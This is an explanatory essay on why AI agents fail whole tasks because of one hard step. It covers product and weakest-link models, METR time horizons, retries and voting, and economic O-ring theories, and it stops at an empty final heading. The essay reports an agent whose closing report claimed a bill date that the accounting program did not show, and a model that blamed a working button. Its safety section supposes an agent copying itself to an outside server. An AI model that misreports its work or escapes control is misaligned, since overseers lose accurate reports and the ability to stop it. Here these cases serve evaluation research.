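# When one hard subtask keeps an AI agent from finishing a whole task

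## How one subtask can block a whole task

An AI agent is a language model that acts in a loop. It receives a goal and some tools, such as a web browser or a command line, then chooses an action, sees the result, and chooses again until it stops. The software around the model is called the harness. *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right*, by the AI company Hugging Face, describes the harness as the layer that calls the model, handles its tool calls and decides when to stop. The harness also supplies the model's memory and sets limits on time and money. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, count the model and harness together as the agent. This makes sense because an agent can fail at a step either because the model cannot do it or because nobody gave the model the tool.

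A step can be a single click or a small job such as creating an invoice. Per-step reliability is the probability that an agent gets a given step right once it has reached that step. End-to-end success is the share of attempts in which the agent completes the whole task without human help. Evaluators can't rely on the agent's own report to measure it. In an example from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, a flight-booking agent ends its run with "Your flight has been booked", but the outcome depends on whether the airline's database holds a reservation.

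An agent can complete most of a task and still fail it. *SaaS-Bench* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) contains 106 office tasks on 23 real business applications. In one of them, the agent had to approve an employee's expense claim in the personnel system, enter a vendor, a bill and a payment in the accounting program, and log the job as done in a customer database. Claude Opus 4.6 spent 210 steps on it. The claim went through with the right total and line items, and the payment settled the bill in full. But the agent dated the bill 19 March, and the instructions required 20 March. At step 124, the agent wrote in its notes that the date was wrong and that it planned to correct it. At step 165, it marked the bill as complete in its notes. Its closing report gave the date as 20 March, although the accounting program still showed 19 March. The agent earned 16 of 20 points, and the task counted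 as failed.

The gap between credit earned and tasks finished is too wide for strict scoring alone to explain, although all-or-nothing scoring does fail a task for errors that many offices would consider trivial, such as a bill dated a day early. Of the 14 models that Shi and colleagues tested in the spring of 2026, the best earned 43.9% of the available credit and finished 3.8% of the tasks. *Beyond the Leaderboard*, a July 2026 review of agent failures across many benchmarks, reports that agents that get the large majority of individual tool calls right frequently fail the composed task. Newer models have not closed the gap. In *FeatureArc* (2026), a test in which coding agents extend a piece of software over several requests, agents passed the first stage 62.7% of the time and the whole chain 28.5% of the time.

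### Many small risks, or one step the agent cannot do

If an agent handles every step well but none perfectly, each step carries a small chance of a mistake, and over a hundred steps those chances add up until a clean run is rare. This is called the product model because its simplest form multiplies the reliabilities of the steps. If it is right, a different step should go wrong each time, a second attempt should sometimes work where the first did not, and improving any step should help a little. Some of what Shi and colleagues saw fits these predictions. When they gave four of the AI models three attempts at each task and kept the best, scores rose by about eight percentage points.

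Suppose an agent does ninety-nine steps dependably but cannot do the hundredth. It will almost never finish the whole task, however much the other ninety-nine steps improve. This is the weakest-link model, and the hundredth step is called the gating step, or bottleneck. Retrying does not help, because the agent makes the same error on nearly every attempt. Such errors are called systematic, and they occur even in controlled settings. On one puzzle in *LEAD* (2026), most moves had almost no errors, but a few went wrong more than half the time, so consistently that majority votes among repeated answers could not correct them.

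The two models call for different remedies and, more importantly here, lead to different expectations about the future. They are hard to tell apart from a total score, because an agent that makes random mistakes and an agent that always gets stuck at the same step can both finish 4% of their tasks.

A second office task from *SaaS-Bench* comes close to a pure case of a blocking step. The agent had to create a client company, Arcturus Digital, in the accounting program and attach two invoices, a payment and a journal entry to it. The program's customer form accepts both companies and private persons. If a user fills in a contact's first and last name along with the company name, the program records the customer as a private person and shows no error message. Claude Opus 4.6 filled in the form this way, so it attached every later entry to a customer called Elena Vasquez. The check for the customer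 record was worth 1 of 33 points, but the agent lost 10 points because of the mistake.

Shi and colleagues call this check a chokepoint and report that six of nine models failed it. Three of the six created the wrong kind of customer, and the other three created no customer at all, including one that passed no check anywhere in the task. The remaining three models got the company record right, but none of them finished the task, because their invoices had wrong amounts or their payments had wrong dates. Fixing the blocking step can turn a task from never done into usually done only if the model already does every later step reliably, which is a strong condition.

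### Uneven ability

The idea of a gating step assumes that an agent is much worse at some things than at others. Researchers call this jaggedness. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) defines it as strong ability in some domains alongside deficiency in others, and traces the word to a 2023 study by Dell'Acqua and colleagues of how AI affected the productivity of knowledge workers. These differences in ability are confusing because they do not follow human ideas of difficulty. In her October 2025 talk *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, Helen Toner pointed to models that answered about half of a set of PhD-level science questions but struggled to say whether two lines in a picture crossed once or twice.

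Toner's other example, which is closer to a blocked task, comes from AI Village, an online project in which several models competed to sell merchandise. Google's Gemini set up and ran a web shop, then wrote a blog post complaining about technical faults, including an unresponsive "publish" button. An editor's note explained that the button worked and that Gemini had failed to click it properly. A model that can design a product, describe it and write an essay about selling it still cannot sell it without being able to click the button that puts it on sale.

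A model's weak abilities can improve quickly from one generation to the next. Morris and colleagues used two tests to illustrate their method. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored about two standard deviations above the human average on a mathematics competition and one below it on a set of visual puzzles, where it scored 41% against a human average of 64%. Its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 75% on the puzzles. This shows that a model can go from below the human average to above it in one generation, but two tests and two models cannot establish a trend, and a puzzle score does not measure whether a model can finish a whole task.

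### Mollick's claim and Hughes's reverse salient

Ethan Mollick, a Wharton professor and co-author of the 2023 study, described the consequence for whole tasks in *The Shape of AI*, published in his newsletter One Useful Thing in December 2025. "A system is only as functional as its worst components," he wrote. He concluded that a single weakness can make it seem that AI will never do a task, even when it already has most of the abilities the task requires. Because AI companies concentrate on whatever is holding their systems back, he argued, the weakness may disappear abruptly, and "we won't get much warning when they break through."

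Mollick's main example is the slide deck. AI companies had long tried to get their models to make presentations, usually by having them write code that builds the slides. The models improved at this, but the results stayed somewhat dull. The intellectually demanding part is reading a book, choosing its main points and condensing them into slides, and by Mollick's account models had been able to do that for over a year. Then Google released an image generator, Nano Banana Pro, that could render coherent text and follow a detailed brief. NotebookLM, a Google application, used it to draw each slide as a single image, in almost any style the user asked for. This method could not have worked when image quality was low.

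Mollick's example is persuasive about how suddenly the change came, but it is a single case described in hindsight. Mollick does not discuss that image generation blocked only one way of making a slide deck. AI could already make decks by writing code, and was getting better at it, so which subtask is the bottleneck depends on the method. Image generation had also been improving for years. In Mollick's running test, a picture of an otter using wifi on a plane, the results went from a crude image in 2021 to a wall of convincing photographs in 2025. Slides drawn as pictures arrived suddenly because gradual improvement had made the images good enough to use, so somebody watching image quality would have had some warning. Users could not edit the new slides, because they were pictures.

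Some bottlenecks lie outside the model. Mollick also describes a study in which GPT-4.1, with suitable prompting and support, reproduced and updated twelve Cochrane reviews, which are exhaustive surveys of medical evidence. In two days, it did work that would traditionally have taken about twelve work-years. The system could not open supplementary files or email trial authors to ask for unpublished data, so a human expert still had to finish the job, although these gaps accounted for less than 1% of the errors. A harness can supply an email account, so this kind of bottleneck can be removed without a new model.

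Mollick calls the weakness that holds back everything else a "reverse salient", a term he borrows from Thomas Hughes, a historian of technology who wrote about the building of electric power networks. In *We Get the Technology We Deserve*, a 1985 American Heritage interview, Hughes recalled a college lecture on the battle of Verdun. The instructor used the phrase for a deep German bulge into the French line, where the French then had to concentrate their forces. Hughes applied it to inventions such as Edison's lighting system, which needed generators, wiring and lamps. As long as the lamp filaments burned out quickly, nobody could develop the rest. Hughes preferred the phrase to "bottleneck", which he found too rigid for a front that advances and falls back unevenly.

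One complication for Mollick's use of Hughes is that fixing one problem tends to create the next. Hughes (1991), in *From Deterministic Dynamos to Seamless-Web Systems*, describes how shipbuilders replaced wooden hulls with iron and installed electric motors, which disturbed the magnetic compass that had worked well enough on wooden ships. Longer-range guns made the compass errors more serious, so several inventors turned to the gyrocompass, which magnetic fields do not disturb.

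Inventors often knew which problem was blocking them, but they could not predict when they would solve it. In *How Did The Heroic Inventors Do It?*, in Invention & Technology, Hughes describes how they found problems by reading patent notices and technical journals. He notes that five men in three countries patented motors and generators for the same new kind of alternating current almost simultaneously. In October 1878, Edison told a newspaper that he had solved the main problems of electric lighting, which he would not do for at least another year, and promised 500,000 lamps for downtown New York. Four years later his system supplied 12,843. Being able to identify a blocking step does not guarantee being able to predict when it will be solved.

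### Why it matters for safety

Much of the worry about advanced AI concerns loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop a system. Morris and colleagues argue that a very jagged system may lack the breadth to carry out complex plans without people filling its gaps, which arguably makes loss of control less likely than with an evenly capable agent. They add that catastrophic acts, such as planning a biological attack, rarely depend on one narrow skill. A missing ability therefore acts as an unintended safety barrier. But companies have a strong incentive to remove that barrier, because an ability that would complete a dangerous plan, such as keeping track of a goal for weeks, would also complete many profitable ones.

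An agent might fail all of a hundred attempts to copy itself to an outside server and keep itself running there. If the failures come from many small risks spread across the task, later models should succeed twice in a hundred attempts, then ten times, and evaluators would see the danger grow gradually. If one step blocks the agent, a hundred failures are consistent with it lacking one skill or ten. The transcripts show how it performed up to that step, but not how it would do afterward. A long record of failures is therefore weak evidence of how close the agent is to succeeding, unless evaluators also find out how it would do on the steps after the one that blocks it.

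Finding the step that blocked a task can be difficult even after the run is over. In one run that Wang and colleagues discuss, an agent was asked to get the address of a software repository from a coworker, Alex Turner, over a simulated company's chat system. The agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. Wang and colleagues also traced 88 failed runs in which people had already labeled the decisive mistake, and in 37 of them they placed the origin of the failure earlier than the human label. Some disagreement is natural, because the origin of a failure and its decisive mistake are slightly different things, and a language model did the tracing. But if the point where a finished run went wrong is open to dispute, it is even harder to predict which step will block a task that no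 agent has yet completed.

Can anyone identify the gating step before an agent gets past it? Does general progress in AI gradually make such steps easier, so that a careful observer would notice, or does it remove them suddenly?

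## Two formal models of failure over many steps

Suppose a task has n steps, the agent must get all of them right, and any mistake is final. End-to-end success P is then the product of the per-step reliabilities:

P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Each p covers only the attempts that reach its step, so the formula is true by the rules of probability. Multiplying success rates measured on each step in isolation adds an assumption about agents, namely that they do as well on a step within the full task as on that step alone. An agent that reaches step fifteen of a task arrives with its own notes, files and perhaps unnoticed mistakes, so it may do better or worse there than on step fifteen alone. Benchmarks that test both single subtasks and whole chains do find gaps between the product and the measured success rate on the whole chain.

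If every step is equally hard, the formula simplifies to P = pⁿ. An agent that is 95% reliable at each of twenty steps finishes the task 36% of the time. In this even task, no single step causes most of the failures, and perfecting one would raise the completion rate only to 38%. Making all twenty steps 96% reliable would raise it to 44%, and making them all 99% reliable would raise it to 82%.

### Measuring tasks by human time

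Testing this on real work requires counting steps, and nobody has a good way to do that. Filling in a customer form could be one step or a dozen. METR, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, avoids the problem by measuring how long a task takes a person. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) collected 170 tasks, mostly in software. The tasks range from short ones, such as picking out the shell script from four file names (three seconds), to long ones, such as speeding up a program that tests trading strategies (eight hours). Skilled professionals were timed on most of the tasks, and each one's length was the geometric mean of their successful times, an average that dampens outliers. Each AI agent then made about eight attempts at each task, each scored as a pass or a fail.

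Agents succeed less often on longer tasks. For each agent, Kwa and colleagues fitted a curve to that decline:

P = σ(β × (log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

Here t is how long the task takes a human. The logistic function σ(x) is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1 and equals 50% at x = 0, so the agent has an even chance of completing a task of length h, which METR calls its 50% time horizon. β sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. GPT-2, from 2019, had a horizon of two seconds, and o3, from 2025, had one of 110 minutes. Over those six years, the horizon of the best models doubled about every 207 days.

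The horizon measures task difficulty, though people often take it for the length of time an agent can work alone. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than a person would. METR (2026) later enlarged the collection to 228 tasks and raised the number that take a person eight hours or more from 14 to 31. But METR warned in May 2026 that readings above 16 hours on this collection were unreliable.

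### Ord's half-life

The philosopher Toby Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, revisits a simpler curve that he had proposed in 2025. His idea was that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute's worth of human work, however far into the task it has got. Statisticians call the chance of failing in the next moment, given survival so far, the hazard rate. Radioactive atoms have a constant hazard rate, and an agent with one would have a half-life, just as they do. The half-life would equal its 50% horizon:

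P = ½^(t/h)

This is the product model with equal steps, written for continuous time. If each step of the even task takes a person six minutes, the whole task takes two hours and the agent's half-life is about 81 minutes. The agent would finish a four-hour task of the same kind 13% of the time, because that is two two-hour tasks in a row and 0.36 × 0.36 is 0.13. It would succeed 80% of the time only on tasks of up to 26 minutes, and 99% of the time only on tasks of little more than one minute.

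Ord's curve has one adjustable number where METR's has two, and it has a plausible rationale, that longer tasks contain more places to fail. Its constant hazard implies that the 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon, but Kwa and colleagues found it to be between a quarter and a sixth.

Gus Hamilton (2026) refitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, the standard next step up in complexity, which allows the hazard to change:

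P = e^(−(t/λ)^k)

The number λ stretches the curve along the time axis, and k sets its shape. With k = 1 the hazard is constant, as Ord had proposed, and with k below 1 it falls as tasks lengthen. Hamilton estimated k at between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading models and about 0.37 for the human professionals. Ord was convinced because k was clearly below 1 for every model. A better fit alone would not have persuaded him, since an extra adjustable number always improves the fit.

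For a given horizon, a lower k raises the success rate on long tasks but makes short ones less dependable. Three workers with the same two-hour horizon and k values of 1, 0.6 and 0.37 would succeed on an eight-hour task 6%, 20% and 31% of the time. On a twelve-minute task, they would succeed 93%, 84% and 74% of the time.

It is still unclear which curve is right. Hamilton's version fit better than METR's logistic curve for seven models and worse for seven. The two curves are nearly the same in the middle and differ at the extremes, where there is little data. Ord points out that the 99% horizon under the Weibull curve is about a twentieth of the one under METR's curve, and he calls horizons at that level "deeply uncertain". So knowing which curve fits an agent's typical performance isn't enough to determine how long a task it can be trusted with.

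A falling hazard does not necessarily mean that an agent makes fewer mistakes as it works, although Hamilton suggests something like this. METR's data compare short tasks with long ones, and a mixture of easy and hard tasks is enough to make the hazard fall. If each step is 99% reliable in half of all tasks and 90% reliable in the other half, the average chance of failing at the first step is 5.5%. By the twenty-first step it is 2.2%, even though the agent's reliability within each task has not changed, because most of the runs that have not yet failed are on easy tasks.

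Human time is also a poor measure of the number of steps over part of its range. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used the results of 26 AI models to estimate how hard each of METR's 228 tasks is for AI. Difficulty rises fairly steadily with human time overall, but it barely changes between two and thirty minutes. If longer tasks were longer strings of equal steps, a thirty-minute task should be much harder than a two-minute one. Noisy timings may explain some of this, since METR (2026) estimates that only about four in five individual timings fall within a factor of three of a task's true length. Another possibility is that success in this range depends on the hardest step and very little on the number of steps.

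### When one step decides

If one step is far less reliable than the others, the product comes out close to that step's reliability:

P ≈ the smallest p

The product can never be larger than its smallest factor, so the agent's chance of finishing the task can't exceed its chance of completing the hardest step. For example, a "blocked task" might have nineteen steps that are 99% reliable and one that is 5% reliable. Its steps average 94% reliability, almost the same as in the even task, but the agent finishes it 4% of the time instead of 36%.

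| Reliability of the twenty steps | End-to-end success |
|---|---|
| All twenty at 95% (the even task) | 36% |
| Nineteen at 99%, one at 5% (the blocked task) | 4% |
| Nineteen at 99.9%, one at 5% | 5% |
| Nineteen at 99%, one at 90% | 74% |
| Eighteen at 99%, one at 20%, one at 5% | 0.8% |
| Eighteen at 99%, one at 20%, one at 90% | 15% |
| Eighteen at 99%, two at 90% | 68% |

Making the nineteen easy steps ten times less error-prone raises P by one percentage point, while raising the hard step's success rate to 90% raises P by seventy. The weakest-link model uses the same arithmetic as the product model, but with uneven success rates. Multiplying any step's p by 1.01 multiplies P by 1.01. An easy step at 99% can improve by only about that much, while the hard step can improve almost twentyfold.

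The last three rows show what happens when a task has two hard steps. Solving the harder one raises the agent's success rate from 0.8% to 15%, and solving both raises it to 68%, so removing the first bottleneck can help less than expected. Something similar happened in the Arcturus Digital office task, where three models got past the customer form that had stopped six others but still did not finish. If the 5% step comes first, only about five attempts in a hundred reach the second hard step.

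### Always or never

A smooth decline in success rate with task length does not show that individual tasks behave like the even task. Suppose an agent always succeeds at 95% of all possible steps and always fails at the other 5%, and each task draws twenty steps at random. The agent will finish the roughly 36% of tasks that contain no impossible step. An even task with a 95% chance of success at each step gives the same success rate at this and every other length. But at twenty steps, the agent has about a 36% chance of finishing any given even task, whereas in the first case it always finishes some tasks and never finishes the rest.

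To tell the two models apart, evaluators have to run the same agent on the same task repeatedly, as METR does. GPT-5 succeeded about half the time on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours. METR reports that it succeeded every time on around a third of these tasks, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If every attempt had been an independent coin flip, even with only six attempts per task, about 3% of the tasks would have had the same result every time.

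The same pattern holds across the whole data set. Nguyen and Fithian calculate that if each attempt were independent, with a chance of success that depended only on the agent and the task's length, about 60% of the sets of repeated attempts would either all succeed or all fail. In fact, 83% do. This is strong evidence that much of an agent's failure depends on the particular task rather than chance. It is weaker evidence for gating steps, because these results would look the same whether an agent couldn't do one step, five steps, or any of the task. Experiments that locate individual errors, such as those on puzzles, can help distinguish these cases.

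### Retries and votes

Developers can often make an agent more reliable by running it more than once, but how much this helps depends on the kind of failure.

Suppose there is a reliable way to check whether the hard step of the blocked task was done correctly. If an agent has a 5% chance of success on each attempt and can try fifty times, it succeeds at least once with probability 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or 92%. The whole task then succeeds 76% of the time, up from 4%. Repeated attempts can therefore get an agent past a step it nearly always fails, without any improvement in the model, as long as attempts use few resources and failed ones do nothing irreversible.

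The check has to be very good, however. Suppose an agent gets the right answer on 5% of its tries, and the checker accepts every right answer but also one wrong answer in twenty. Each try then has a 5% chance of producing a right answer and a 4.75% chance of producing a wrong one that the checker accepts. Over fifty tries, the checker will almost certainly accept something, but the accepted answer will be right only about half the time.

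Retries also require a real chance of success on each attempt. If an agent gets a step right 5% of the time on average, every attempt might have a one-in-twenty chance. Or the agent might always get the step right in one version of the task out of twenty and never in the other nineteen, in which case fifty tries achieve no more than one. METR's figures for GPT-5 allow a rough estimate of the effect. The agent always passes a third of the tasks and has mixed results on another third, so unlimited attempts and a perfect checker would raise its success rate from about half to about two thirds, but no further. Independent attempts would have raised it to nearly 100%.

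Whether a second attempt differs from the first depends partly on the agent. Kwa and colleagues read 31 failed runs by a late-2023 version of GPT-4 and attributed 12 of them to the agent repeating actions that had already failed. For o1, a later model, they attributed 2 of 32 failed runs to this. The later model seems better at trying something else, although it gave up too early in 16 of its 32 failed runs, compared with 8 of 31 for GPT-4.

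Without a checker, developers can have the agent answer several times and take the majority answer. Voting makes a step more reliable if the agent usually gets it right, and less reliable if the agent usually gets it wrong. With eleven votes, a step that the agent gets right 90% of the time becomes right more than 99.9% of the time, while one that it gets right 40% of the time drops to 25%. Eleven votes at every step would raise the success rate on the even task from 36% to practically 100%. On the blocked task, they would make the nineteen easy steps practically certain to succeed but cut the hard one from 5% to about six in a million, so the agent would do far worse than without voting.

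These figures assume that the wrong answers agree with each other. If the wrong attempts all give different answers, a right answer with 40% of the votes can still get the most votes. But systematic errors tend to produce the same wrong answer, which is why majority voting failed on the hard moves in the *LEAD* puzzle.

Agents can also fix their own mistakes during a run, which breaks the assumption that any mistake is final. On the even task, an agent that notices and fixes half of its errors raises its success rate per step from 95% to 97.5% and finishes 60% of the time instead of 36%. Fixing mistakes helps much less on a blocked task if it takes the same ability the agent lacked when it made the error.

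### How fast the whole task arrives

So far the reliabilities have been fixed. To ask whether a gating step makes progress sudden, let them improve. Suppose that general capability is a single number C that rises with each new model, and that the reliability of each step follows a logistic curve in it:

p = σ(a × (C − d))

The difficulty of the step, d, is the capability at which the agent gets it right half the time, and a is the slope of the curve. Rearranging gives a × (C − d) = ln(p / (1 − p)), from which we can calculate the capability C needed for a given reliability p.

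If one step of a task is hard and the agent never fails the others, the end-to-end success rate p equals the reliability of the hard step. Raising p from 10% to 90% moves ln(p / (1 − p)) from −2.2 to 2.2, so capability has to rise by 4.4/a.

For a task with twenty equal steps to succeed 10% of the time, each step must be 89.1% reliable, the twentieth root of 0.1. For the task to succeed 90% of the time, each step must be 99.5% reliable. That takes ln(p / (1 − p)) from 2.1 to 5.2, so capability has to rise by only about 3.1/a. The success rate climbs faster here because all twenty steps improve at once and their gains multiply. Even a task with thousands of equal steps needs a rise of about 3.1/a.

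On these assumptions, a single gating step slows the climb by about 40%. A sudden jump must have another cause, such as a hard step with an unusually steep curve. The two cases differ in what an evaluator can see beforehand.

| End-to-end success | Reliability of each of twenty equal steps | Reliability of a single gating step |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 79% | 1% |
| 10% | 89% | 10% |
| 50% | 97% | 50% |
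| 90% | 99.5% | 90% |

When the agent finishes the task of equal steps once in a hundred attempts, it already gets each step right about 79% of the time. Its success rate on each step rises from 10% to 79% while it still completes almost no tasks. That rise takes a capability gain of 3.5/a, which is more than the gain needed to raise its success rate on the whole task from 10% to 90%. Scoring the steps therefore shows progress well before the agent starts to finish the task regularly.

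In the task with a gating step, the other nineteen steps already succeed every time. When end-to-end success rises from 1% to 50%, the average over all twenty steps rises only from 95% to 97.5%. The only informative number is the reliability of the hard step. An evaluator who knows which step that is can start the agent there and test it directly. Otherwise the evaluator must run the whole task, and if the true success rate is 1%, a hundred runs have only a 63% chance of producing even one success.

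But an evaluator who can do that many runs gets a longer warning with the gating step. Capability must rise by 2.4/a to take whole-task success from 1% to 10% with a gating step, compared with 0.75/a with twenty equal steps. So the common worry that a weakest link gives no warning holds for partial credit but not for large numbers of complete attempts.

### From capability to calendar time

METR's curve has the same logistic form, with the logarithm of the horizon in place of capability, so it gives a rough idea of the time involved. If the 80% horizon is one-fifth of the 50% horizon, the horizon has to grow about 160-fold to raise the success rate on the average task of a given length from 10% to 90%. That is a little over seven doublings, which take about four years at 207 days each, or just under three years at 143 days, the pace that Kwa and colleagues measured among 2024 models. The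 doubling time seems fairly solid. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human timings, and the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation. However, a systematic error in the timings could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3.

Individual tasks can go from failure to success in much less than three years, because the average curve combines tasks of the same length that become doable at different dates. METR gives examples from two consecutive models, Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. The older model did not always pass six of the publicly available tasks. The newer model's success rate rose from 0% to 100% on one of them, from 0% to 83% on another and from 25% to 100% on a third, but stayed at 0% on a fourth. METR chose these tasks because they had raised the newer model's horizon, so they are not a fair sample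 of how often tasks flip.

Even a measured success rate of zero is uncertain. A model that fails all eight attempts could still have a true success rate as high as 31%, since a model with that rate would fail all eight about one time in twenty. Some apparent jumps from never succeeding to always succeeding may therefore be smaller improvements, from sometimes succeeding to usually succeeding.

The derivation also assumes that one number describes capability. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no measure of AI ability is an interval scale, meaning one on which each extra unit represents the same amount of improvement. If he is right, the units of 4.4/a and 3.1/a may represent unequal amounts of improvement, and the claim that gating steps are slower could fail under a different measure. The table of reliabilities does not depend on the choice of measure. When an agent completes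 the whole task 1% of the time, it completes each of twenty equal steps 79% of the time.

The slopes may differ too. METR found that a logistic curve with one common slope for all models predicted unseen results better than a separate slope for each model, which gives some support for treating a as stable from one generation to the next. The finding doesn't show that different steps share a slope, and reliability at some steps does not rise with general capability. The system that updated medical reviews had no email account, so its reliability at contacting trial authors would go from zero to high once somebody supplied one, whatever happened to general capability.

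The staircase in the earlier table came from improving one hard step while holding the other fixed. If both steps improve together with general capability, the harder one limits end-to-end success throughout, and success rises smoothly with no plateau in the middle. A staircase appears when the steps improve one at a time, for example because a company trains its model on a particular weakness or adds a tool. Such targeted work can also produce an abrupt change, which general progress does not under these assumptions.

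METR's newest results suggest that AI models are much worse at some steps than at others. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) extended METR's measurements in November 2026 to tasks that Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes as much longer and more open-ended. Some capabilities kept growing exponentially, but when METR asked models to design new tests of AI ability, its researchers judged none of the designs useful. A research project that needed such a design would fail every time, however long the model's time horizon on the surrounding programming.

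## Economic models of the last task left to people

If an AI agent could program a new test of AI ability but not design a useful one, a company that needed the test would ask a researcher to design it and leave the programming to the agent. Measures of end-to-end success leave out this division of work, but economists start with it. They study how much more people can produce when machines do part of a job, what the tasks left to people are then worth, and what changes when a machine takes over the last of them.

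### Kremer's O-ring and Jones's weak links

The space shuttle Challenger launched in record cold in January 1986. The O-rings in its booster rockets, rubber seals between neighboring parts, turned brittle and leaked, and the shuttle exploded. Michael Kremer named his 1993 "O-ring theory" of economic development after the accident. In Kremer's theory, a finished good takes many tasks, and its value depends on how well workers do every one of them:

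Y = q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ

Each q is the quality of one task, on a scale where 1 is perfect. This is the product model with qualities in place of chances of success, so small differences compound in the same way.

Under the formula, improving one task also adds more value when the others go well. Suppose a good takes twenty tasks. If the first nineteen together preserve 40% of its full value, improving the twentieth from 50% to 60% quality adds 4% of that full value. If they preserve 90%, the same improvement adds 9%. In a 2015 passage quoted in *Artificial Intelligence and work* (2022), David Autor used this to explain why automation often helps workers. When machines make some steps cheaper or more reliable, the steps that people still do become worth more.

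On Kremer's scale, quality stops at 1. If it could rise forever, doubling the quality of one task would always double output, and enough of one task could make up for any shortage of another. Charles Jones's 2011 theory of weak links rules that out. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, write it as a formula for total output Y, where Y₁ to Yₙ are the amounts of each task that get done:

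Y = (Y₁^((σ−1)/σ) + … + Yₙ^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. If σ is 1 or more, increasing a single task without limit is enough to increase output without limit. If σ is below 1, every task is essential, and output cannot exceed the amount of the scarcest task.

At σ = 0.5 both exponents equal −1, and the formula becomes simple:

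Y = 1 / (1/Y₁ + … + 1/Yₙ)

Suppose there are twenty tasks, and output is 1 divided by the sum of the reciprocals of the amounts done of each. If one unit of each task gets done, the sum is 20 and output is 1/20. If machines then do an unlimited amount of nineteen of the tasks, those nineteen terms shrink to zero, the sum falls to 1, and output rises twentyfold to 1. Further improvement in those nineteen tasks can't raise output any more. The gain is even smaller when tasks are harder to substitute for one another.

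| Tasks made unlimited, out of twenty | Output gain, σ = 0.5 | Output gain, σ = 0.3 | Output gain, σ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.0 times | 1.3 times | 1.2 times |
| 17 | 6.7 times | 2.3 times | 1.6 times |
| 19 | 20 times | 3.6 times | 2.1 times |
| 20 | no limit | no limit | no limit |

In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, a talk to Stanford alumni, Jones (2026) used the case in the second row to show that making most links in a chain infinitely strong can have only modest effects.

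These gains assume that the people who did the nineteen tasks stop working. If twenty workers each had one task and the nineteen whose tasks were automated joined the twentieth, twenty times as much of the last task would get done. At σ = 0.5, total output would then rise 400-fold instead of twentyfold, so reassigning workers can matter as much as automating their tasks.

### What the worker does with the freed time

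*O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) builds its theory on that freed time. The economist Alex Imas explains the model step by step in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* A worker divides a fixed number of hours among the tasks of a job. The more time a task gets, the better its quality, and the qualities multiply as in Kremer's formula. If the firm rents a machine that does a task at a fixed quality, the worker spreads the same hours over fewer tasks. Gans and Goldfarb call this the focus mechanism.

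Suppose a job has four tasks and its output is the product of their qualities. Units are chosen so that a worker who divides the day evenly does each task at quality 1, which makes output 1 as well. If a machine takes over one task and does it exactly as well as the worker did, the worker can spend a third more time on each of the other three. The quality of those three rises by a third, and output rises to 4/3 × 4/3 × 4/3, or about 2.4. Even a machine slightly less than half as good as the worker would raise output a little, because the gain on the other three tasks would outweigh the loss on the fourth.

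Firms may automate several tasks at once even when machines improve gradually. Suppose each machine rents for 1.5 units of output. At quality 1, one machine leaves the firm with 2.4 − 1.5 = 0.9, which is less than the 1 it earned without machines. Two machines raise output to 4 and leave 4 − 3 = 1, the same as with no machines. So the firm automates nothing while quality is just below 1, but once quality rises slightly above 1 it automates two tasks together, and output jumps from 1 to 4.

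The last task follows a different pattern. Once machines do the other three, the worker spends the whole day on the fourth and does it at quality 4, up from 1. A machine at quality 2 would therefore be only half as good as the worker. If the firm cared only about output, it would wait until machines reached a quality of about 4, and switching would then raise total output by less than 1%.

But when the firm automates the last task, it also stops paying the worker. At quality 3, three machines and a focused worker produce 108 units, and four machines produce 81. If the worker's pay comes to 30 units, the firm keeps 78 units with the worker and 81 without, so it does better by automating even though output falls by a quarter. Imas stresses that a firm that spends ten million dollars to automate one of twenty tasks still needs somebody for the other nineteen, while the same money spent on a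 job's only remaining human task saves the whole wage. A reader of Imas's essay concluded that workers in such jobs will become more and more valuable until firms suddenly no longer need them.

The first half of that prediction has some support. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists. Jones notes that there are now more radiologists and that they earn more, and attributes this to the many tasks in their job besides reading scans. One occupation can't settle the question, because employment also depends on how many scans hospitals want. Imas gives the example of a firm where each worker goes from making one calculator a day to making ten. If customers don't want more calculators, the firm keeps one worker in ten, however valuable that worker's remaining tasks are.

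*The Last Ten Per Cent*, by Gans, describes the same uncertainty. It responds to Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, who said in May 2026 that if AI does 90% of a job, everyone will do the remaining 10%. If AI takes over document review, lawyers may spend more care on strategy and win more clients, or there may be fewer lawyers. Gans thinks judgment will remain a bottleneck in medicine, management and professional services, and that displacement may be more direct in clerical work.

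Another reason for late gains is that people learn from tasks that machines could do. According to *Workflows and Automation*, a Stanford working paper, workers may keep doing some of these tasks because the practice makes them better at tasks that machines can't do. Automating the first few tasks in a group linked in this way then adds little to output, and automating the rest adds much more.

### Chains of steps with one check at the end

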